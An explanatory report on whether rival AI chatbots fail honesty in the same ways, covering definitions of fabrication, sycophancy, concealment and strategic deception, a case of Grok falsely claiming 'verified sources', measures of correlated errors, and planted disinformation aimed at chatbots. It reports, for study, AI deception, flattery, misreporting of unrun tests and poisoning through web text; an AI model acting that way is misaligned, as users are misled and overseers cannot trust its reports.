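# Correlated honesty failures across competing AI labs and the limits of switching

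## Dishonest AI output and the two checks users have

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that companies train on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Some of those replies are false. A user who suspects a reply is false can ask another company's chatbot the same question, or switch to that company altogether. Neither helps much if both companies' models fail in the same way. Failures are correlated when two or more models fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

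In August 2025, social media users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, where a photograph of an emaciated girl came from. Grok identified it as a picture of seven-year-old Amal Hussain, taken in Yemen in October 2018. The girl was actually nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had taken the picture in Gaza City on August 2, 2025. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that when users challenged the answer, Grok responded that it relied on "verified sources". It later conceded the error, but the next day it placed the photograph in Yemen again. A French lawmaker who had posted the picture was accused of spreading disinformation. AFP also tested Le Chat, a rival chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, which trains its models partly on AFP's articles, and Le Chat also placed the photograph in Yemen.

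### Four kinds of honesty failure

An honesty failure is an output that leaves a user with a false belief the model had grounds to avoid causing. Two chatbots giving the same false answer does not by itself show that either one deceived anybody. Honesty failures come in four kinds, which require different evidence.

Fabrication means stating invented facts, sources or software as real. It is the easiest form of dishonesty to establish, because a checker only has to find that the thing does not exist and doesn't need to know what the model internally represents as true.

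Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. To test for it, an experimenter has to keep the question the same, vary what the user appears to believe, and see whether the answer changes. A wrong answer that pleases the user is weak evidence of sycophancy on its own, since the model might have given the same answer to anyone.

Concealment means leaving out or misreporting what the model itself did, for example reporting that a program passed its tests when the model never ran them. The evidence for it comes from comparing a log of the model's actions with its account of them. A search for false sentences can miss concealment because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, a speaker can deceive by omission without saying anything false. However, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats withheld information as deceptive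 only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression.

Strategic deception means misleading someone to serve a goal the model is pursuing, and it takes the most evidence to establish. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require signs that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the misleading output for that reason. Researchers look for these signs by changing the incentive to deceive, reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, or probing its internal activity.

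In their example, a chatbot tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The user would see the same sentence whichever of three causes produced it. The model may lack good information and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have the negative evidence but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would help it achieve.

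Writers disagree about which of these to call deception. Shi and colleagues use the word for any output that systematically induces false beliefs, while *AI Deception* (2025) reserves it for strategic behavior, which excludes ordinary hallucination. The user is misled either way. Outsiders often cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, which is a more practical difficulty. In those cases, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

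The photograph shows how hard it can be to tell error from deception. If Grok and Le Chat confused one starving child with another, that is an error. Grok also wavered between Gaza and Yemen, but a contradiction is not in itself evidence of deception. The claim to rely on verified sources is harder to excuse. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist, told AFP that a chatbot would typically answer such a question by listing the many places the picture could have come from.

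Diesbach also argued that the correction failed because it changed neither the chatbot's training data nor its alignment. Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This gives it its command of language and most of its knowledge, along with whatever errors the text repeats. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's conduct with example answers, ratings from people or other models, and automatic rewards for success at tasks. The model picks up much of its manner at this stage, including how readily it agrees with people and how often it admits that it does not know. Rival developers draw on overlapping text and use similar methods, so either stage could give their products the same fault.

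### Exit and comparison

Exit, a term from the economist Albert Hirschman, means leaving a provider for a rival. Users who exit are judging a product over time, and they put some pressure on developers, who lose customers if a competitor is more honest. Comparison means checking a single answer by asking a second model the same question. Both checks assume that rivals fail differently.

People make that assumption because it works well elsewhere. If three engineers inspect a bridge and all approve it, their agreement is evidence that it is safe, provided each could have caught what the others missed. Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan write in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* that when the reviewers are AI models with the same blind spots, their failure looks like successful corroboration. A user can't tell from the answers alone whether three models that agree are all right or all wrong.

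Mixon recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer Amir Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve an appeal brief and then ran the result through Claude, Gemini and Grok. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. It is alarming that invented quotations survived three more chatbots, but the case is weaker evidence of correlation than it looks, because a chatbot that polishes the prose without looking up any citations has failed to check the quotations, which is a different mistake from inventing them.

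Better evidence comes from asking many models the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. These are errors of knowledge, so they don't show whether dishonest answers coincide as often.

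### Four meanings of "correlated"

People who say that AI models "all lie" or "all fail the same way" may mean any of four things, which have quite different consequences for users.

The weakest is that every model fails sometimes. That is true, and it defeats neither check. It is the reason for having them.

A stronger claim is that models fail at similar rates, which would make switching less useful. If two models each give false answers to 10 questions in every 100, a user who switches from one to the other is no better off. Comparing their answers may still work very well, though. If the failures are independent, both models give false answers to only 1 question in 100, and when the first gives a false answer, the second is right nine times in ten.

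The models may instead fail on the same items, where an item is one question, request or scenario put to every model, and give the same false answers. This makes comparison less useful, because if both models give the same 10 bad answers, a second opinion confirms all 10. Switching models can still help. Suppose one model fails on 20 questions and the other fails on only 5 of those 20, with the same false answers. Switching to the better model removes three quarters of the falsehoods, but checking its answers against the worse model will confirm the 5 that remain. An item on which every available model fails is a shared failure, and no choice of model helps with it. If the models give different false answers to the same item, the user at least sees a disagreement and knows to look further.

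Finally, models may get worse at the same time. If all developers began rewarding flattery in the same year, exit would not help, because a dissatisfied user would find nothing better elsewhere and no developer would lose customers to a more candid rival. Comparing different models' answers would still help as long as their new failures occurred on different questions.

A trial by the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) has examples of most of these patterns. From February 2026 its reporters put neutral questions about circulating claims to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, just before publishing their own findings. In five months they recorded major errors on 33 such questions. Sorted by developer, the list comes out as follows:

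| Pattern of error | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only one developer's models erred | 18 | ChatGPT took a video game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defenses |
| Two or three developers' models gave the same falsehood | 12 | Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window |
| Models from different developers gave only different falsehoods | 3 | Grok took an AI-generated rally for a real one; ChatGPT called it a car boot sale |

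A rival's chatbot could have exposed the error on the 18 questions in the top row, but might have confirmed it on the 12 in the middle row. On three of those 12, all three companies' models gave the same false answer. The list leaves out questions that every model got right, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates, and 33 questions is a small number.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer interface, not the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims on a retest. The use of links could have made the models' errors more correlated. If the models could not open a picture, they may have been guessing from the same caption, which would push them toward the same mistake whatever their training.

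Planted falsehoods also vary in how many AI products they fool. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated bixonimania, a disease scientists had made up as a test, as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. In early 2026, a journalist posted a web page of invented claims about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's products and ChatGPT were repeating the claims but Claude was not, according to an account Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A user who checked ChatGPT's answer against Claude's would have had reason to doubt it, while checking it against Gemini's would have reassured them.

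### Monoculture, from crops to hiring

People worried about many users depending on one kind of system long before chatbots. A region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to a single pathogen. Computer security researchers applied the same idea to networks of identical machines, where one flaw exposes them all, and legal scholars later applied it to lenders whose credit-scoring methods had converged before the financial crisis. In each case, the danger lies in an unexpected shock, and uniformity looks beneficial until one comes.

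Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that uniformity can cause harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly natural conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if both kept their human evaluators.

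The argument starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that a firm's own list puts first and second, and let σ₁ be the value of the rival's first choice. For the firm that hires second, an independent list is worth more than a shared one by

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

which is the average gap between its first and second choices, counted only when the two lists disagree at the top. On a shared list the first choice is always gone. One of the two conditions is that this quantity is positive.

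As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and a human evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each earns what it would earn by using a human evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. A firm with a human evaluator would earn more if its rival used one too because, by the other condition, a less accurate competitor that hires first leaves better people behind. Both firms are therefore worse off than if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than with human evaluators.

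Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that in a more general version of this market, firms choosing selfishly still achieve at least half of the best possible total. The guarantee requires, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate that condition without limit, there is no upper bound on the loss. This exception is a concern for AI users because a falsehood built into several models is advice that is more likely to be wrong than right.

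Monoculture can also benefit applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms and many applicants, where applicants also have preferences. If all firms use the same noisy score, an applicant who scores well gets offers everywhere and chooses their favorite, so applicants are better off on average than under independent evaluation. Firms do worse, because with many independent evaluations the market selects almost exactly the strongest candidates, at least when extreme evaluation errors are rare enough. Some strong applicants also do worse, because one bad score counts against them at every firm and makes them less likely to be hired at all.

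That average gain depends on a fixed number of jobs. When one applicant is shut out, another gets the job, so the number of people left without one does not change. Correct answers from a chatbot are not limited in number, so a user who gets the same falsehood from three companies does not free up a true answer for someone else. As in hiring, though, another try has value. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, let q be the chance that a single model errs on a given case. With k models trained on independent data, the chance that all of them err is q to the power k, so three models that each err one time in five all err together less than one time in a hundred. If their errors coincide completely, the chance stays at one in five however many models the user consults.

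## How to measure whether models fail together

The failures of real models lie somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. To measure where, researchers give every model the same questions, grade the answers, and compare how often the models fail on the same questions with how often independent models would. This comparison requires an assumption about how independent models would behave, called a null model. Much of the disagreement about AI monoculture is about which null model is reasonable.

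### Comparing two models

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. It mostly reflects the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right on 95 percent of items must agree on at least 90 percent, even if they never fail on the same item. On one public leaderboard that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the two models' accuracy and whether the same company made both explained about 87 percent of the variation in raw agreement between pairs.

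Agreement between models isn't a fault in itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that diversity for its own sake may only add arbitrary wrong answers. Users benefit when models are each accurate but make different errors, because at least one is then likely to be right.

Error consistency, a measure that Kim and colleagues credit to Geirhos and colleagues (2020), corrects for accuracy. Here two models "agree" on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of items that each gets right. If they are independent, both are right on p₁p₂ of the items and both are wrong on (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

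expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 80 percent of items and their errors are independent, they would be expected to both be right on 64 percent and both be wrong on 4 percent, for a total agreement of 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. A negative score means their failures overlap less than expected by chance.

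Two models can have a low score even when their failures overlap as much as possible. If one model is right on 90 percent of items and the other on 60 percent, they can agree on at most 70 percent, and the highest possible score is 0.29. They reach that score when the weaker model fails on every item the stronger one fails on, which is the worst case for a user who hopes the weaker model will catch the stronger one's mistakes.

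Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement, although a user would see them conflict. A variant by Goel and colleagues counts such cases as disagreement. Kim and colleagues instead look only at questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the two chose the same wrong answer. If each question has K options and the models guess randomly among the wrong ones, they would match 1/(K − 1) of the time.

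Of these measures, agreement when both models are wrong comes closest to capturing the danger of checking one model against another, which is that the second will confirm a falsehood. It has to be combined with how often both models are wrong. Suppose one model errs on 20 of 100 questions, and a second model also errs on 10 of those 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 10, the second model confirms 6 of the 20 falsehoods. It contradicts the other 14, but its own answer is also wrong on 4 of them.

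### Counting shared failures

For more than two models, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a ratio. It divides the share of items on which every model fails by the share expected if failures were independent:

ratio = observed rate of shared failure / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ to fₖ are the separate failure rates of the k models. If three models each fail on 30 percent of items, independent failures would coincide on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If all three in fact fail on 12 percent, the ratio is about 4.4.

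The ratio is hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate models because its maximum depends on the failure rates. For three models, the maximum is about 11 if each fails on 30 percent of items and 10,000 if each fails on 1 percent.

Data from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, show how much this matters. They used an audit of commercial systems that companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu sold between 2020 and 2022. The systems recognized facial emotions, spoken commands, or whether a text was positive or negative. Three rival systems handled each of eleven datasets, and on all eleven they failed together more often than independence predicts. Five of the datasets give the following results, with the last two columns calculated from the published failure rates:

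| Dataset | Best system failed | All three failed | Ratio to independence | Share of best system's failures that both rivals shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

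Rivals can help more on a dataset with a much higher ratio. On the AMNIST digits, where the ratio is 200, at least one rival got the right answer in nearly nine out of ten cases where the best system failed. On the DIGIT recordings, where the ratio is 5, that happened in only about four out of ten. The last column is more useful to someone who has the best product and wonders whether another would help. Across the eleven datasets, all the rivals typically failed too in about half of the cases where the best system failed.

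Shared failures were also slow to disappear. Toups and colleagues examined every case where a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Items that both rivals also got wrong made up 27 percent of the system's earlier errors, but only 10 percent of the errors it corrected. When Amazon's system improved on a set of Chinese-language reviews, it corrected 78 shared failures and introduced 78 new ones. Most of its improvement came on items that both competitors already got right, so a customer could have had those correct answers earlier by switching.

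Human errors can be correlated too. In the same work, two dermatologists and two AI models judged 656 images of skin lesions. Within each pair, both were right or both were wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. Finding correlated errors among AI models therefore does not show that a human second opinion would be more independent.

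Shared components are a reason to suspect that models will fail together, but they can't replace measuring whether the models do. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate records drawn from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally shared more failures, even though average error rates hardly changed. Building on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Image classifiers adapted from a foundation model called CLIP shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch on a set of celebrity photographs. The researchers guessed that CLIP's much broader training had kept the adapted classifiers from learning the quirks of that set.

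The largest body of evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. All the employers used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received a negative recommendation for all ten. The null model, which estimated how often ten different, randomly chosen applicants would all be turned down for the same ten jobs, predicted a lower rate.

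They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to a more realistic range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Additional applications still helped, but each helped less than it would have with independent models.

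For contrast, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had invented the applicants and designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so the result doesn't show that a single vendor causes correlation or that many separate employers avoid it. Real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice without any common software, and these differences alone make rejections cluster. The same problem arises with AI models because some questions are harder than others.

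### What the leaderboards show

For language models, the broadest evidence comes from leaderboards that record each model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues used two of these. Stanford's HELM had results for 71 models from 15 companies on 14,042 questions with four options each. A leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had results for 349 models, mostly open ones that anyone can download and modify, on 12,032 questions that usually had ten options.

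On HELM, pairs of models agreed on errors 60 percent of the time, against a chance rate of 33 percent. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against a chance rate of 13 percent. Agreement exceeded chance for 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM and all of those on Hugging Face.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate what makes a pair more alike, holding the other measured factors fixed:

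- If one company made both models, agreement on errors was higher by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on Hugging Face.
- If both models had the same underlying architecture, it was higher by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Developers of proprietary models often don't disclose this, so HELM offers no equivalent figure.
- Accuracy had a large effect on HELM. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of their joint errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 74 percent. On Hugging Face the corresponding rise is from about 40 to 45 percent.

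The effect of accuracy on shared errors is the most worrying for users, since people who leave one leading chatbot usually go to another. Changing companies avoids only the small extra correlation between models of the same company. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and if the pattern has continued, today's leading models would agree on their errors even more often. This is an extrapolation, and accurate models could also agree for less worrying reasons. The questions they still get wrong may be the ones with a single very tempting wrong option. And if the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

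One third is also too low a chance rate when some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 70 percent of mistaken answers and the others attract 15 percent each. When two independent models are both wrong, they will then agree about 54 percent of the time (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is much closer than one third to the 60 percent on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible.

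In their appendix, an average pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on only 24 percent of the HELM questions that at least one of them got wrong, so a user who asked both would have seen them disagree on the other 76 percent. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose to about 32 percent, which still left disagreement on roughly two thirds of the questions.

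Averages can hide pairs of models that are nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who switched from one to the other would have kept essentially the same errors.

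Correlated errors also distort the grades that models give each other. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, that model tended to overrate less accurate models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Capability also mattered more than developer in a simulated financial market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied a stock's true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the rest of their trades moved together. Across the 21 pairs, more capable models were significantly more correlated,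 whether capability was measured by an academic test or by people's preferences between chatbots. Having the same developer made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with one measure and 0.28 with the other).

The finding about developers rests on only three pairs of models from the same company, because the seven models came from a list of eight, two from each of four companies. An effect would have to be very large to show up in three pairs. The remainders can also include sensible reactions to volatility or to an analyst's opinion, not just mistakes, so more capable models might resemble each other because they react more sensibly.

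Ross and colleagues also tested the effect of false information. They filled each simulated market with traders running on a single model and gave every trader the same eight comments per round. When the comments were neutral, every order pushed the price toward its true value. When they all claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 percent for one of Google's Gemini models and to 54 and 42 percent for two of Anthropic's Claude models. Because each model traded in its own market, the experiment did not measure whether rival models err at the same time. It does show that a common false input can mislead models from different companies, as the links in Full Fact's trial may have done.

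### Allowing for difficulty

All the null models so far treat every item as equally hard. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of the items in the easy half of a test and 50 percent of those in the hard half, and their failures are independent within each half. Each model fails on 30 percent of the items overall, so the simple null model predicts that both will fail on 9 percent. But both fail on 1 percent of the easy half and 25 percent of the hard half, which averages 13 percent. The difference in difficulty alone gives them an error consistency of 0.19.

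With three models, the expected rate of shared failure rises from 2.7 to 6.3 percent. In the earlier example, three such models all failed on 12 percent of items, and this much variation in difficulty would account for slightly more than half of those shared failures.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this reasoning to the two leaderboards, using slightly different sets of 72 and 451 models. (Garg also worked on the earlier analysis by Kim and colleagues.) They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In their version, the probability that model j is correct on item i is

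Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers subtracted this predicted probability from the actual result, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and checked whether what was left over was correlated between models.

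An analysis that gave every item the same difficulty found strong correlations between models, like those in earlier work. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence alone, much of the apparent monoculture results from some questions being harder than others.

Their next experiment undermines that conclusion. When they repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably have more in common than models from different companies, the leftover correlation almost vanished. It reappeared among the OpenAI models as they added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 57 simpler programs that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests looked independent when analyzed by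 themselves, and their similarity became visible only after the researchers added other kinds of programs, including artificial ones that succeeded at random.

This happens because the method estimates how hard each item is from the models' own failures. If every model in the sample fails an item, the method classifies the item as hard. Only a different sort of model that gets the item right can reveal that the failure was peculiar to the group. Correlation is therefore hardest to detect when it is strongest, and the method can miss it entirely if the models are similar enough.

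Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough null model can explain away any correlation. With m models, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. If an analyst defines a separate type of item for each pattern, the type determines every model's result and no correlation remains. When the researchers allowed each model up to 64 separate abilities instead of one, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards moved toward zero. No statistical test can determine how flexible the null model should be, so analysts have to decide beforehand which similarities they regard as innocent. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable null models and investigating any conflict between the results.

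The researchers did this themselves by describing each model with two abilities. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched developer and model family rather than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The researchers took this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed accuracy. The models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too similar for the method to tell, and the researchers left the question open.

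This result is hard to apply to competition between AI companies. The clear finding comes from a leaderboard full of open models, many of them modified versions of one another, so similarity within families is expected. The question remains undecided on HELM, which includes the GPT and Claude models that rival companies sell to the public.

Human labels offer a way to measure difficulty without relying on the models. Toups and colleagues had ten people's labels for each image in one set of facial expressions. Shared failures were more common on images that people disagreed about, but they exceeded the rate expected if the models failed independently even where the labelers were unanimous. On skin images that both dermatologists got right, however, the two AI models failed together no more often than chance, although this result rests on 356 images and the judgment of two doctors. Toups and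 colleagues also calculated that, for variation in difficulty alone to explain their results, about a quarter of items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they considered extreme.

### What a user can do with the answer

The argument over difficulty is about why models fail together. But someone who gets the same falsehood from two chatbots is no better off if the question was hard than if the companies trained their models on the same bad sources. In the example with an easy and a hard half, a second model fails on 43 percent of the items the first model fails on, compared with 30 percent if failures were independent across the whole test. The 43 percent figure is the relevant one for anyone who can't tell which half a question belongs to. Toups and colleagues likewise argue that when every system fails a person, the harm is no smaller because the case was difficult.

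What a user should do next depends on why the models failed together. If the question itself is hard, perhaps because the evidence is thin or the photograph is blurred, another model with similar abilities will probably struggle too, and the user needs better evidence. If the models failed because of how the companies trained them, a model with different training might easily get the answer right. Jo and colleagues' method can't separate these two causes. For example, a myth that appears all over the web could mislead every model that learned from it, and the method would count the question as hard. Toups and colleagues also note that an item may be difficult only because all the models have similar gaps in their training data.

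### From factual errors to dishonesty

Most of these data measure factual errors or misclassifications, not deception. A model that picks the wrong answer on a chemistry test may not have had any way to know the right one, so its error may not be an honesty failure. Dishonest answers might overlap less than these errors do if each company shapes its model's behavior differently, or more if they all reward the same bad habits.

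Researchers can use the same formulas for deception if they record whether each model misled the user on each item. They need results for each item because models with the same average rate of deception may deceive users in the same scenarios or in different ones.

The chance rate also depends on the kind of failure. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so independent models will often choose the same one. A fabricated court case could have almost any name, so two models that invent the same case are very unlikely to have done so by coincidence. An identical fabrication is therefore much stronger evidence of a common source than an identical wrong option, although Jo and colleagues say it remains unclear what null model would suit free-form text. A test for shared sycophancy should compare which answers change with the user's stated opinion. If two models give the same wrong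 answer whatever opinion the user states, they share an error, but that error isn't sycophancy.

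## What models inherit from shared text

If two companies' models refer to the same nonexistent software or repeat the same false story, they most likely learned from the same text. That text might be ordinary web pages with gaps and errors, propaganda written for chatbots to pick up, stories about scheming machines, or the output of other models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these sources than for others.

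### Gaps and errors in ordinary web text

The leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps. They can only infer overlap from mistakes that the models share.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested how often models make up the names of crates, the packages programmers use to share code in the language Rust. The researchers gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and checked every crate name in the resulting code against a list of real ones. Of 48,494 names, 22 percent were not on the list. The rate ranged from 16 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

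In nearly half of these errors, the wrong name matched a real component. For example, the models often treated thread, a component of Rust's standard library, as a separate package. Of the distinct mistakes of this kind, 55 percent appeared in more than one model's code, compared with 25 percent of the wrong names that matched no real component.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of wrong names that both produced by the number that either produced. This ratio averaged 0.44 for misplaced components and 0.16 for other wrong names. If two models make equally many mistakes, the second repeats about 61 percent of the first one's misplaced components and about 28 percent of its other wrong names. A programmer who asks two models for help with the same task would see less repetition, because the count includes cases where the models used the same wrong name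 in different tasks.

This is fairly good news for anyone who compares models, since only the names that match nothing real are clear fabrications, and rivals shared those much less. Still, 25 percent is a lot for invented names. One reason is that about 86 percent of the names were within five single-character changes of a real package, such as httpresponse for http-response, and two models can easily make the same mistake with the same real name.

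Some of the overlap may come from the software that extracted names from the code rather than from the models. Five of the ten most frequent wrong names are ordinary Rust terms with a stray "t" in front, such as thashset and tu32. This looks like an extraction error, which would inflate both the error rate and the overlap.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models share mistakes because their training text covers Rust poorly. This would explain why, within Alibaba's Qwen family, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) erred about as often as one with half a billion. Another result fits less well. When the researchers gave three models a list of relevant real packages and a reminder about the components that models most often misplace, error rates fell by at most two percentage points, and one rose slightly. If the models had merely lacked the information,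 supplying it should have helped more. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the models may be carrying over habits from Python, where the two kinds of name look alike.

The evidence that models share these errors is correlational, and the explanation is conjecture. To test the explanation, someone would have to train a model on better Rust text and see whether the errors went away.

### Text planted for chatbots

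Some people publish falsehoods on the web so that chatbots will repeat them. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence chatbots' answers rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about a story that a Russian influence operation had made up, in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reported that six of the ten repeated it as fact: Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Inflection's Pi, and the chatbots of Mistral and Meta.

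A single case like this doesn't show that chatbots repeat the same false claims more often than chance would produce. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news a little more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. If ten chatbots each erred independently at that rate, six or more would repeat any given false claim about 3 percent of the time, and an audit of ten claims would have a nearly 30 percent chance of finding at least one such case. The pooled rate doesn't show whether the chatbots' actual errors overlapped more than that.

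Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The six chatbots mostly did well, and better than four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of the questions. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the falsehood. The results show that chatbots often don't repeat planted stories, but they don't establish that chatbots have improved, because the questions and products differed from those in the earlier audits.

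These audits also don't show whether a chatbot got a planted story from its training data or from a live web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that in the year to August 2025 developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, and that both changes improved some answers but also spread more misinformation. Perplexity cited social media posts as its sources for the Moldovan story. The invented claims about hot-dog-eating reporters spread within a day, too quickly to have come from training data.

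Whether a product repeats a falsehood from live search depends on which pages it finds and trusts that day. Two products built on the same training text may therefore disagree, while two with nothing else in common may agree because both looked up the same page.

The wording of the questions could also explain some of the false answers. For example, a question about why Ukraine bombed a monastery already contains the falsehood, so a sycophantic model, one inclined to agree with users, could repeat it without ever having encountered the planted text. The audits are therefore correlational evidence about where the false answers came from. The bixonimania and hot dog contest hoaxes came closer to a causal test because their claims had no other source, but each was a single case.

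### Stories about deceptive machines

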